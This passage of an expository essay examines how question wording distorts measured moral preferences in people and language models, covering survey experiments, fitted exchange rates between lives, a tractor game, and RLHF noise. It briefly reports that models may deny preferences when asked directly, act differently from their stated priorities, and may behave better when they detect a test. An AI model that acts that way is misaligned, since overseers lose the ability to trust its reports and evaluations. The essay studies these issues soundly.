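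Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe use the middle group for their main results. With those estimates, the average person facing the choice described above stands to gain 20 points. Under neutral wording, her dislike of being ahead counts for 0.194 × 150, or about 29 points, so she leaves things as they are. Under market wording, it counts for only about 15 points, so she sells. With the reminder, her Kantian concern subtracts another 0.228 × 130, or about 30 points, from her gain, so she no longer wants to sell.

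The market wording therefore roughly halved people's apparent dislike of being ahead but hardly changed their Kantian concern. In the narrowest group, however, neither difference is significant. The main estimate of Kantian concern is also imprecise, so the market wording could have lowered that concern by as much as 0.19.

The Kantian estimate comes from the drop in selfish choices after the reminder, but the reminder may not have caused the whole drop. In the data behind these estimates, the reminder always came in the second round, so people could have become less selfish through practice or boredom. When the researchers compared separate groups in their first round, the drop with neutral wording was only half as large (about 7 points).

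Besides changing the labels, the market instructions asked participants to imagine that the buyer was willing to pay the price, which could suggest that he had accepted the risk of a bad deal. Someone who thinks buyers should look after themselves but strangers deserve protection could answer the two versions differently without contradicting herself. An analyst who ignored the wording would wrongly conclude that people in the market group cared half as much about inequality in general.

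### Size and direction

To compare these effects, we can convert the percentages into differences in Bradley-Terry scores. A difference of 1 point is large, nearly as big as the drop in support for the Swiss repository.

| What changed in the question | Option | Share choosing it | Change in score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching instead of choosing or rating | Direct killing that saves more people | 53% → 86% | +1.7 | Strong: appeared within and between groups |
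| An audience, on a price list | Donation instead of €100 | 48% → 72% | +1.0 | Strong, from one experiment |
| An audience, with a direct question | Donation instead of €100 | 59% → 63% | +0.2 | Could be chance |
| Price list instead of a direct question, weak image concern | Donation instead of €100 | 59% → 48% | −0.4 | Marginal |
| Price list instead of a direct question, strong image concern | Donation instead of €100 | 63% → 72% | +0.4 | Marginal |
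| Market wording, no reminder about roles | Selfish option | 44% → 58% | +0.6 | Strong, from one experiment |
| Market wording, with the reminder | Selfish option | 37% → 40% | +0.1 | Could be chance between groups, but clearer within them |

People who have to answer with an amount often give more weight to amounts and less to moral objections, as in Irwin and Baron's studies of prices and Landy and colleagues' matching questions. But in Bartels and Medin's fish problem, the students with protected values looked stricter when they named a limit than when they answered yes or no. Someone who names a limit may be thinking about how the answer will look, or may find it easier to write down a very strict number than to keep saying no.

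Most of these studies used students, and several of the effects come from a single experiment. Even if all the effects proved reliable, an analyst couldn't correct for them with one adjustment. She might decide that price lists understate people's concern for others, because they produced fewer donations in private, and add 0.4 points to the score of every moral option. That would double the error for people who had answered in front of a committee, because the list had already raised their scores for those options by 0.4.

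## Language models asked to trade lives and money

Researchers can ask a language model hundreds of thousands of trade questions, with the options in both orders and in several wordings. Asking people the same questions in as many forms would take far more time and money, so wording effects are easier to measure in models, although a model's answers may not mean the same thing as a person's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted exchange rates to such answers and reported that a widely used model placed very different values on lives in different countries. In later tests, the rates depended heavily on the wording and setting of the question.

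### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Each question described two outcomes, A and B, and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to reply with one letter. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times and presented every pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour a letter regardless of what it stands for.

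They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry that gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*²:

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%.

To find exchange rates, they used outcomes that differed only in number, such as saving 10 or 500 people of one nationality from terminal illness. For each nationality they fitted the curve

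U(N) = a·ln N + b

Here *b* is the utility of saving one person, and *a* measures how much the answers depend on the number saved. Each doubling of *N* adds the same amount of utility. Setting two curves equal gives the exchange rate.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 for both of two countries, while *b* is 1 for country X and 0 for country Y. Saving one person from X has a utility of 1. Saving *N* people from Y has the same utility when 0.5·ln N = 1, which gives about 7.4 people. If *a* is 0.6 for Y instead, the exchange rate depends on how many lives are saved. Saving one life in X then has the same utility as saving about 5.3 in Y, but saving 100 lives in X has the same utility as saving about 246 in Y, or 2.5 for each life in X.

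A high rate can come from a weak preference. When both curves have the same *a*, the rate is exp((bX − bY)/a), so it can be high because the model strongly favours X or because its answers depend little on the number of people. Suppose the rate is 10 and the two variances add up to 1. The model then picks one person from X over one person from Y about 87% of the time if *a* is 0.5, but only 59% of the time if *a* is 0.1.

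### The rates for GPT-4o

Mazeika and colleagues reported that in answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Nigerian lives ranked highest among the eleven nationalities compared, and American lives lowest. In a similar comparison of religions, one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. They noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

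The answers were fairly consistent. In the largest of the 23 models tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. As with the human participants in the war dilemma, consistent answers in one format don't show that a model would trade at the same rates in another.

Mazeika and colleagues did vary the format by translating the questions into six other languages, altering the punctuation, relabelling the options and rephrasing the request. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But a correlation across a long list of varied outcomes can stay high while an exchange rate changes a lot. In the example above, raising *b* for country Y from 0 to 1 would cut the rate from 7.4 to 1, but would hardly affect the correlation if only a few outcomes on the list involved lives in Y.

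### A dispute about what the question asks

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that models might be choosing which piece of news they would rather hear. Doctors save people every day, so hearing that they have saved one more stranger changes little, while hearing that you are about to receive $30 is a pleasant surprise. Someone could prefer to hear about the money without being willing to let anybody die for $30.

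The critic had found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, chose $30 over saving a life 68% of the time, explaining that the money would bring it a tangible benefit. With the options in the opposite order, it almost always chose the life. When Mazeika tried the question, the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic repeated it, the results switched between roughly 60% for the money and 90% for the life. Mazeika also pointed out that sums of money were near the bottom of the fitted ranking, so odd answers like this one had little effect on the exchange rates between lives.

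The critic then reran the experiment with options that also stated what would be lost. Instead of choosing between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims, the model chose between saving the Christians while the Muslims died and saving the Muslims while the Christians died. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Losses stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
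| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The critic doubted that the last few tenths meant anything, because the method is noisy. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, while the published figure was about ten. When the losses were stated, GPT-4o-mini also chose the life over the $30 more than 99.9% of the time.

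These results show that the rates depend on the wording, but they don't prove that the model's earlier answers were about news. The new wording puts both numbers into each option, which could make the answers depend more on the numbers. That would mean a larger *a*, which would bring the rates closer to 1 even if the answers favoured the same groups as before. Mentioning the deaths of members of a religious group might also prompt the even-handed answers that developers encourage.

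Mazeika replied that the team had meant the model to compare two states of the world with an assumed starting point, and had not designed the options to be mutually exclusive. Options that also state who dies describe different states, so he wouldn't expect their utilities to be identical. That is a fair defence of the fitted utilities, but it weakens the claim that GPT-4o would "trade off" American lives for Japanese ones, because a trade means giving something up.

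He later argued that the lives questions did imply exclusivity, because they described people "who would otherwise die". The critic answered that, judging by the released code, the published chart came from a version without those words. Mazeika had said earlier that adding them made little difference to the utilities. In any case, the phrase means only that the people in a group would die if they weren't rescued, which doesn't imply that rescuing them prevents the rescue of the other group.

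The two also discussed the models' habit of favouring one answer letter. The paper treats this as a way of expressing indifference when a question forces a choice. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to pick A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Averaging the answers across both orders of the options turns a constant A into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. The critic found this argument persuasive.

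The better fit is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show whether the result reflects indifference or a conflict between strong reasons, as in choosing between one's mother and a thousand strangers. Averages can also misrepresent what a model does. The critic's first results for GPT-4o-mini would average to about 66% for saving the life, although the model chose the life 32% of the time with the options in one order and nearly always in the other.

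Mazeika also mentioned that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. He compared this to the difference between people's quick and considered judgments. One reader concluded that the effect disappears entirely in reasoning models, but Mazeika gave no figures. If he is right, the published rates are a poor guide to what a model would choose if it reasoned before deciding who gets treatment.

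Another critic pointed out how much people might read into the phrase "willing to trade off". They might think that GPT-4o would advise an army to sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, or accept more deaths among American employees if it ran a company. The experiment didn't test either of these. Mazeika and colleagues did ask open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict more than single-letter answers, but these questions were also hypothetical.

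### Newer models and other settings

In October 2025, a blogger applied a similar method to newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that saving a white person was worth an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's choices implied almost equal values for most racial groups, but about a twentieth as much for white people. Grok 4 Fast's choices implied roughly equal values across race and sex. The unequal rates were therefore not unique to GPT-4o, although the critic's objections to the wording apply here too.

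The rerun also tested wording by accident. In GPT-5's results, "undocumented immigrants" had about the same value as legal immigrants, while "illegal aliens" had roughly an eleventh of that value. Because "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" describe the same people, at least part of such a rate must reflect the tone of the label rather than a judgment about whose life matters more.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the effect of setting more systematically, with over 1.2 million choices by five models. They asked the same questions either on their own or within a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate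 of 4 into about 10 or 1.6.

Reasoning therefore doesn't make the rates stable, even if it brings them closer to 1. More capable models weren't steadier either. In a separate test that ranked countries on traits such as culture and democracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings, while the smallest model did so in 15. Some of this variation may be appropriate, since a model writing a Reddit post may be imitating a Reddit user.

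The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It ranks people, companies and countries with a Bradley-Terry model, using questions such as whose growing influence the model would welcome more. Its questions don't involve numbers of lives, so it gives no exchange rates like those reported for GPT-4o. It also drops refusals before fitting the scores, although they would be the most interesting part of the data for someone studying protected values. If a model declined most comparisons between two people on the grounds that they were improper, the scores would rest on the few it answered.

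### Stated weights and actual decisions

A model's choices may reveal its priorities better than its own description of them does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this with medical cases. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers they inferred how much weight the model gave to each kind of error.

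Suppose a model thinks a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, and treats a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, ruling out the illness has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The model should defer if the loss from deferring is 0.5, but diagnose the illness if that loss is 1. Yamin and colleagues checked how often models' actual decisions matched this kind of calculation, using either the losses a model reported or those inferred from its choices.

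| Model | Match with reported costs, in general | Match with reported costs, for the case at hand | Match with inferred costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same kind of decisions they then used for scoring. Some models also deferred almost every time, and a near-zero cost of deferring is enough to predict that. Still, the large gaps for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are good evidence against relying on a model's stated priorities.

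The inferred costs also varied. When the researchers added a probability of illness to the question, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. Weights inferred from choices can therefore describe behaviour well in one setting but not in another.

### Paying fuel to spare an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) used a game to test whether models would give up fuel to spare animals. Nine models each drove tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually took 2 extra units. The tractor in the paper's example started with 208 units, and no tractor in the study ran out.

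The instructions affected the models' choices far more than the price did. One version told the models that their team's score would depend partly on their morality, without defining morality. Five of the six models with reasoning switched on killed the animal in under 6% of encounters with this version. Without that statement, all six killed it in more than 84%. When the version that mentioned morality also included four lines about how the tractor worked, the rate rose from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a neutral passage of the same length made no difference.

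In the version without morality, the models probably killed some animals they could have spared without using any fuel, because about a fifth of swerves required none and death rates were so high. Their choices therefore look more like a failure to consider the animals at all than a judgment that an animal's life was worth less than 2 units of fuel, which is what an analyst who saw only this version might conclude. The version with morality isn't a clean measure of the models' values either, because the models were told that morality would count towards their score.

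Four of the six models responded to the cost of swerving. This is evidence of a price effect, but not of crowding out, because nobody offered the models a reward for sparing animals.

### Whether payment crowds out anything in a model

No published experiment appears to have tested whether paying a language model for a moral act makes it less likely to do it. The closest studies offered models imaginary money for ordinary tasks.

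Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving sudokus. Promising pay for correct answers had no detectable effect on accuracy. In the comparable experiment with IQ questions, students did better for one shekel and perhaps worse for a tenth of a shekel. But the models already scored 100% on addition and over 90% on two other tasks, so extra effort could have done little to raise those scores.

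*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found that promising five older models $1,000 for a task raised their reported motivation and made them more likely to choose that task over another, but did not reliably improve their work. Models can evidently produce the responses people associate with being paid, even though they cannot spend the money.

Wording effects carry over to language models more clearly than the other findings about people, although the causes may differ. Market wording made students in Toulouse more selfish, and it might do the same to a model simply because the model learned from human writing about buying and selling.

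Paying may relieve a day-care parent's guilt about being late, but there is no evidence that a model feels anything similar. A model might still behave as though it cared about its image, since developers train models on answers that human judges prefer. Brazilek and colleagues left animals out of the scoring rules partly because models can often tell when someone is testing them. A model that behaved better whenever it detected a test would resemble a participant in front of the Bonn committee, whether or not it wanted to look good.

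The information explanation doesn't require a model to have feelings. A model that reads an offer of payment for getting vaccinated could infer that the vaccine is risky, as some hesitant Americans seem to have done.

The tractor game could test crowding out directly. Researchers could offer no fuel, a little fuel or a lot of fuel for each animal spared. They could start from the instructions under which Gemini 2.5 Flash killed 39% of the animals, so that the death rate has room to rise or fall. If the small reward led to more deaths than no reward, that would be strong crowding out in behaviour. The game couldn't show lasting harm like that in Haifa, though, because a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier rewards, makes each decision.

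## What a preference learner gets wrong, and how the questions can be changed

In a tractor game with fuel rewards, the model would gain something by sparing an animal, but most preference learners rely on questions in which nobody gains anything, whatever the answer. If a real payment can weaken a moral motive, a question that mentions money may distort the answer too, but we can only conclude this if the question contains whatever made the real payment harmful.

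### From paid acts to hypothetical trades

The three explanations of crowding out each need something different, and a survey question supplies only part of it.

| Explanation | What it needs | Whether a hypothetical question supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An offer from someone who may know more than the person does | Sometimes. The Swiss question said that parliament had approved the compensation, but a sum that the researcher obviously made up tells people little |
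| Changed meaning | A relationship or norm that money can alter | Partly. Words like "buyer" can bring market norms to mind, but no real relationship with a teacher or neighbour changes |
| Image | Someone to impress, and a payment that makes a good deed weaker evidence of character | The interviewer or the respondent's own conscience can be the audience, but the money usually has the opposite effect |

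The last row needs explaining. A gift card makes giving blood look less impressive because the donor is rewarded for it. In a trade-framed comparison, someone who picks the moral option gives up the money, which makes her look more principled. Concern for image could therefore reduce blood donations but increase the number of moral answers in a survey.

The Swiss repository question was more like the gift card, because residents would have received the money for accepting a public burden. The fall in support therefore doesn't show which way answers change when the money is a reward for giving up something moral.

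A survey question also can't easily reproduce the lasting harm in Haifa, which built up over weeks.

Research on paid acts is therefore a good reason to check trade-framed questions, but it can't show how much they distort answers or in which direction. To measure that, we need experiments that change the question but keep the options the same, such as the one in Toulouse, where market wording made people more selfish.

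### One score for two wordings

Suppose a survey asks whether a town should keep a wetland or let a developer have it for $2 million. Half the respondents read a neutral description of the two plans, and 73% of them choose to keep it. The other half read that a buyer has made an offer and that the town can sell, and 50% of them choose to keep it.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the wetland scores 1.0 points higher than the money with the neutral wording and the same as the money with the trade wording. An analyst who pools the answers finds that 61.5% chose the wetland, which gives a gap of 0.47 points. The model then predicts 61.5% for both groups, which is 11.5 percentage points too low for the neutral wording and 11.5 too high for the trade wording.

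The pooled figure also depends on what share of people saw each wording. The gap would be 0.09 if nine in ten had read the trade version, and 0.88 if one in ten had. Surveying more people in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still describe neither group.

We can add the wording to the model as a separate term:

P(wetland over money) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d + w)))

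Here *d* is the difference between the two options' scores, and *w* is the amount the wording adds in the wetland's favour. An analyst who uses only the trade wording learns that *d* + *w* is zero. People may value the two options equally and the wording may have no effect, or *d* may be 1 and *w* may be −1. More answers to the same question can't show which is true.

By using both wordings, the analyst learns that *w* is 1.0 points higher in one than in the other, but to get *d* they still have to assume that one wording has no effect. If the "neutral" wording pushed people half a point towards the wetland, *d* would be 0.5.

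These errors carry over into exchange rates. In the road-crossing example, a life was worth 3 points, or $6 million. If a question's wording took one point off the option of saving a life, the apparent rate would fall to $4 million.

Some of the learner's conclusions would still be correct. If the trade wording takes one point off the value people give every natural site when they weigh it against money, the gap between a wetland and a forest stays the same. The learner could still rank the two sites correctly, but it would put the wrong price on both.

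### Looking for a neutral question

Researchers can check the effect of wording more easily when they know the right answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a simple driving game in which players lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned the rules and then compared 50 pairs of short stretches of driving.

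One group of nine people answered the question "Which path do you prefer?", which the researchers chose because it seemed unlikely to influence anyone. Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and their choices followed the points earned on each stretch slightly more closely than the first group's did. A third group said which path reflected better decision-making, and their answers hardly differed from the first group's.

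A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked one group which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. Instead, people in that group shifted significantly towards judging how well the vehicle had been driven. We can't conclude much about any particular phrase from groups this small, but the follow-up shows that even careful designers can misjudge a phrase's effect.

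The plain question may not have been neutral either. In a related experiment, people with no special training tended to judge a path more by the quality of the driving than by the points it earned. To say which path you prefer, you have to decide what makes a path better, and people seem to choose a standard even when they aren't given one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity, since designers can choose a question that suits the model they plan to fit. They could test the idea because they had set the game's points themselves. Models that learned from answers to the reworded questions generally played well more often, though not in every version of the game. An analyst studying the wetland can't check results this way, because nobody knows the wetland's true value.

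The same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's choices between responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that RLHF may treat framing effects and random answers as values, but says that many judgments are probably stable, especially when one response is clearly better.

If no wording is neutral, an analyst can at least choose one that fits the decision she wants to inform. A council that has received an offer for its wetland must consider a sale, so the trade wording may be the right one for predicting its vote. The same wording would be a poor fit for a national park service that never sells land.

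### Choices that express a commitment

Even a perfectly worded question leaves open what a choice means. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen distinguished between sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy if she helps a torture victim because the thought of torture makes her miserable, and helping makes her feel better. She acts from commitment if she isn't personally distressed but helps because she thinks torture is wrong. Someone acting from commitment may choose an option that leaves her worse off than another available option, so her choice doesn't reveal what would be best for her.

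Suppose a woman has promised to visit her uncle on Saturday. A friend offers her $50 to help at a market stall instead. She would enjoy the stall more, but she keeps her promise. A preference learner infers that a visit to her uncle is worth more than $50 to her. If it managed her diary, it might spend $50 of her money to arrange another visit next Saturday, when she has promised nothing and would rather stay at home.

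*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference is only a ranking of one option above another. A learner that doesn't know a person's reasons for the ranking can't tell how she would want it to act in a new situation. The paper also points out that people who compare a language model's responses are usually judging which one better meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than reporting what they personally want.

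Developers can make bad decisions if they confuse what users would enjoy with what users think a model should do. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that could reproduce copyrighted short stories, but that doesn't show they think the model should do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want developers to train each AI system to meet norms that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate. People's choices would still be useful evidence about those norms.

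They also doubt that people can always put their values on one scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding $100 to one option should make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't.

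A defender of preferences can reply that the learner described the options too crudely. If "visiting after a promise" and "visiting without one" are different options, a single ranking fits everything the woman did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a score for a whole sequence of events can represent promise-keeping. The learner could also try to learn what a person would want if she knew more, or model her preferences as depending on other people's preferences and on social norms. The penalty for taboo trades is another such change.

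This is a good reply, but it makes the model harder to learn. If the analyst can redefine the options freely enough, some ranking will fit any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A model in which she most wants to buy exactly ten apples and then two oranges would fit perfectly, but it would be no use for predicting what she will buy next. To avoid this, the analyst has to know in advance which distinctions matter, such as whether there was a promise, and may not be able to learn this from the choices alone.

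The two sides disagree less in practice than this suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. They object to extending such scores to hard moral dilemmas or to a person's whole life.

### How often people change their answers

People sometimes answer the same question differently, and an analyst needs to know how often before she attributes a change to the wording. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* measured this by asking people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

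The larger of its two experiments analysed 52 people. Participants departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion, and 1% of the time or less on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed. In the smaller experiment, with 19 people, the rate was about 10% for the one pair that really divided opinion. Few of these departures can have been slips, because participants in the larger experiment had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

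These figures imply that roughly one in five people will give different answers when asked the same divisive question twice. So if an experimenter asks the same people about the wetland in two wordings and a fifth of them switch, the wording may have had no effect. The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes go both ways and largely cancel out, whereas a fall from 73% to 50% means many more people moved towards the money than away from it.

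The 50% is also ambiguous because half the town may firmly want to sell, or the trade wording may have confused everyone into answering at random. Repeating the question can distinguish these cases, as it did for one pair of kidney patients. Patient A would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. They also differed in waiting time, working hours and weight. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time, but each person stuck to their usual choice 86% of the time on average. If they had answered at random, that figure would have been around 60%. The analyst could likewise ask each person the trade version twice. If they are guessing, half of them will contradict themselves.

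Models fitted to these answers also varied. Two models of the same person, each fitted to a different session, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed on 73%. About half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could come from fitting a model to just 60 answers, rather than from any change in the person. When the researchers fitted models to simulated answers that all followed one fixed rule, the models still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

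People were least consistent when the fitted scores of the two patients were close (a correlation of 0.43 between consistency and the gap in scores). Part of this link may arise because the scores came partly from the same inconsistent answers. If the link is real, it makes exchange rates hard to estimate, because the most informative questions, where a person is close to switching from one option to the other, are also the ones she answers least reliably.

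The kidney answers were still much steadier than some political opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes older survey research by Converse in which people asked the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Two weeks may be too short to show such changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) continues this line of work and again repeats six kidney pairs twice in each session, which helps separate momentary wavering from a change of mind.

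### Rules that no single comparison reveals

A person who cares about the overall pattern of decisions can be consistent and still give answers that mislead the learner. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, because what she prefers in one case depends on what happens in the others.

For example, suppose a charity has two food parcels, each of which can go to a woman's nephew or to a stranger. She puts 90% of the weight on the nephew and the stranger getting one parcel each, and 10% on helping her nephew. In a survey, she has to say who should get the first parcel. Equality doesn't favor either answer, because it depends on who gets the second parcel, so she picks her nephew because she slightly prefers to help him. When the question is about the second parcel, she picks him again for the same reason.

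A learner that takes each answer at face value gives both parcels to the nephew. This allocation scores 0.10 by the woman's own weights, while one parcel each would score 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this, no learner can work out how much she cares about equality from such questions, however many it asks.

A less extreme wish can also mislead the learner. If she wants 60% of the parcels to go to one group and 40% to the other, she will favour the first group each time she is asked about a single parcel. The learner may then give that group every parcel.

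The proof assumes that when she thinks about one parcel, she treats all the possibilities for the other parcel alike. A real respondent might guess that the stranger will get the second parcel, and her answer would depend on that guess. This could make her answers more or less informative, but the learner wouldn't know what she had guessed.

Someone who preferred a young kidney patient to an old one in a single pair might not have wanted the nearly twofold gap in matches that Freedman and colleagues found in their simulations. The researchers didn't ask about that gap in any of their 28 pairs.

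### Answers under inner conflict

Some people also can't say which option they prefer, because they have strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of this in interviews with 20 people, who each talked through three kidney decisions. They found hesitation, self-correction or discomfort in 18 of them. One participant, choosing between 10 more years for a patient with a dependant and 20 more years for a patient without one, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

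Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when such people have to choose anyway. The simulated respondents weighed five features of each candidate and, when undecided, resolved the choice in one of three ways. The table shows how much worse the learned rule's decisions were than the best available. The average loss is a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible gap.

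| What undecided respondents did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

On average, the rule still made good decisions, but its estimates of how much each feature mattered were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. These errors matter more for exchange rates than for decisions. For instance, when respondents fell back on their top priority, the learner gave that priority 0.13 too much weight on average, out of a total of 1. If the true weights of the top two priorities were 0.50 and 0.25, the first would be worth twice as much as the second. Adding 0.13 to the first and shrinking the others in proportion would make it appear to be worth 3.4 times as much.

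Letting people say that they are undecided could solve this and also speed up learning. Suppose the learner is estimating how many extra years of life would outweigh having a dependant. It has already found that 5 years are too few for a particular woman and that 20 are enough. If it makes her choose at 10 years, her choice can only narrow the range to 5–10 or 10–20. If she says she is undecided, the number is probably close to 10.

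In one set of simulations, a learner that used reports of indecision got its total error in the weights below 0.05 (out of a possible 2) after about 25 questions, and to 0.014 after 100. A learner that forced a choice was still at 0.16, even though the simulated respondents resolved their indecision exactly as its model assumed. A learner that threw away undecided answers did worst, at 0.34, because it lost information about the closest cases. Forcing a choice worked better only when respondents were undecided about nearly everything.

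These results assume that people report indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real respondents might report it too often to save effort. Their learner also chose each question based on earlier answers, a technique called active learning, so the benefit might be smaller with a fixed list of questions.

Active learning has its own weaknesses. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared it with asking random questions in simulations where people's preferences changed partway through. Active learning recovered well when there were few features to weigh. When there were many features and the change was drastic, it did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its questions to suit preferences the person no longer had. It also lost its advantage when the learner's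 model was badly wrong, but it coped better when people wavered only between options of similar value. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers should find out how stable people's answers are before relying on active learning.

### Changing the questions

An analyst can respond to these problems in several ways, and each has a cost.

| Change | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
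| Vary the wording | How much the answers depend on it | Fewer answers for each wording, and no proof of which is right |
| Repeat some questions | How often answers change by themselves | Fewer new questions |
| Offer a way not to choose | Indecision and moral objections | Lost data, lazy answers and strategic refusals |
| Ask about priorities directly | Reasons, and rules that cover many cases | Someone has to turn words into a model |

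Varying the wording is the easiest change to make. An analyst who finds a gap of 1.0 with one wording and 0 with another can report both, which is more honest than reporting a single gap of 0.47. But she needs a larger survey, because if she splits the same number of answers between two wordings, the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is about twice that on a single gap estimated from all the answers.

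An option not to choose is harder to design because people decline for different reasons. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people distinguish between being torn and not caring made almost no difference to learning speed. But none of the simulated people objected to the question itself. Someone with a protected value may be sure that the town shouldn't sell the wetland at any price. She needs an option for saying so, separate from "I can't decide".

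How the analyst handles such answers can determine the result. Suppose 40 of 100 residents object to the sale on principle and would pick the wetland if they had to choose. The other 60 are evenly split.

| Treatment of the 40 objectors | Share choosing the wetland | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| They have to choose | 70% | 0.85 |
| They can refuse, and the analyst drops their answers | 50% | 0 |
| They can refuse, and the analyst counts each as half a vote for each side | 50% | 0 |

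Dropping the refusals removes the people who care most about the wetland, and counting refusals as ties treats a firm objection as indifference. Reporting that 40% refused and the rest were evenly divided would be better, although a learner that needs a single score can't use that result directly.

People may also learn to refuse strategically. If objectors know that the analyst drops refusals, they can help the wetland more by choosing it every time than by refusing. If she treats a refusal as a veto, residents who merely dislike the developer can block the sale by claiming a principle. Studies that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite suggest this worry is realistic, because people who believe their answers will train an AI system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they want. Asking for a reason with every refusal would at least make refusing no quicker than answering,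 though it wouldn't stop someone determined to mislead.

Flanigan and Si propose first asking people for their priorities in ordinary language, then using comparisons to work out how much each one matters. The learner could include follow-up questions about why a person gave an answer, and use her replies to add new priorities and reinterpret her earlier answers. If the woman with the nephew had said at the start that nobody should go without, the learner could have replaced the question about one parcel, which can't measure this wish, with a choice between one parcel each and both for her nephew.

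Comparing whole outcomes like this quickly becomes impractical. Two parcels can be allocated in only four ways, but 20 can be allocated in more than a million. An analyst could instead show people a summary, such as how often a proposed rule would match each kind of kidney patient, and ask whether they accept the rule.

Turning priorities into a model also requires judgment. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule scores higher the more often it saves the larger group, or that a rule fails if it ever does anything else. "Never sell nature" is ambiguous in the same way, and how it is read determines whether a large enough offer could ever be acceptable. People may also state priorities that sound good but have little influence on what they do. Flanigan and Si suggest that the learner should stay uncertain about what a person meant and ask again when it matters. They haven't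 tested the method on real people.

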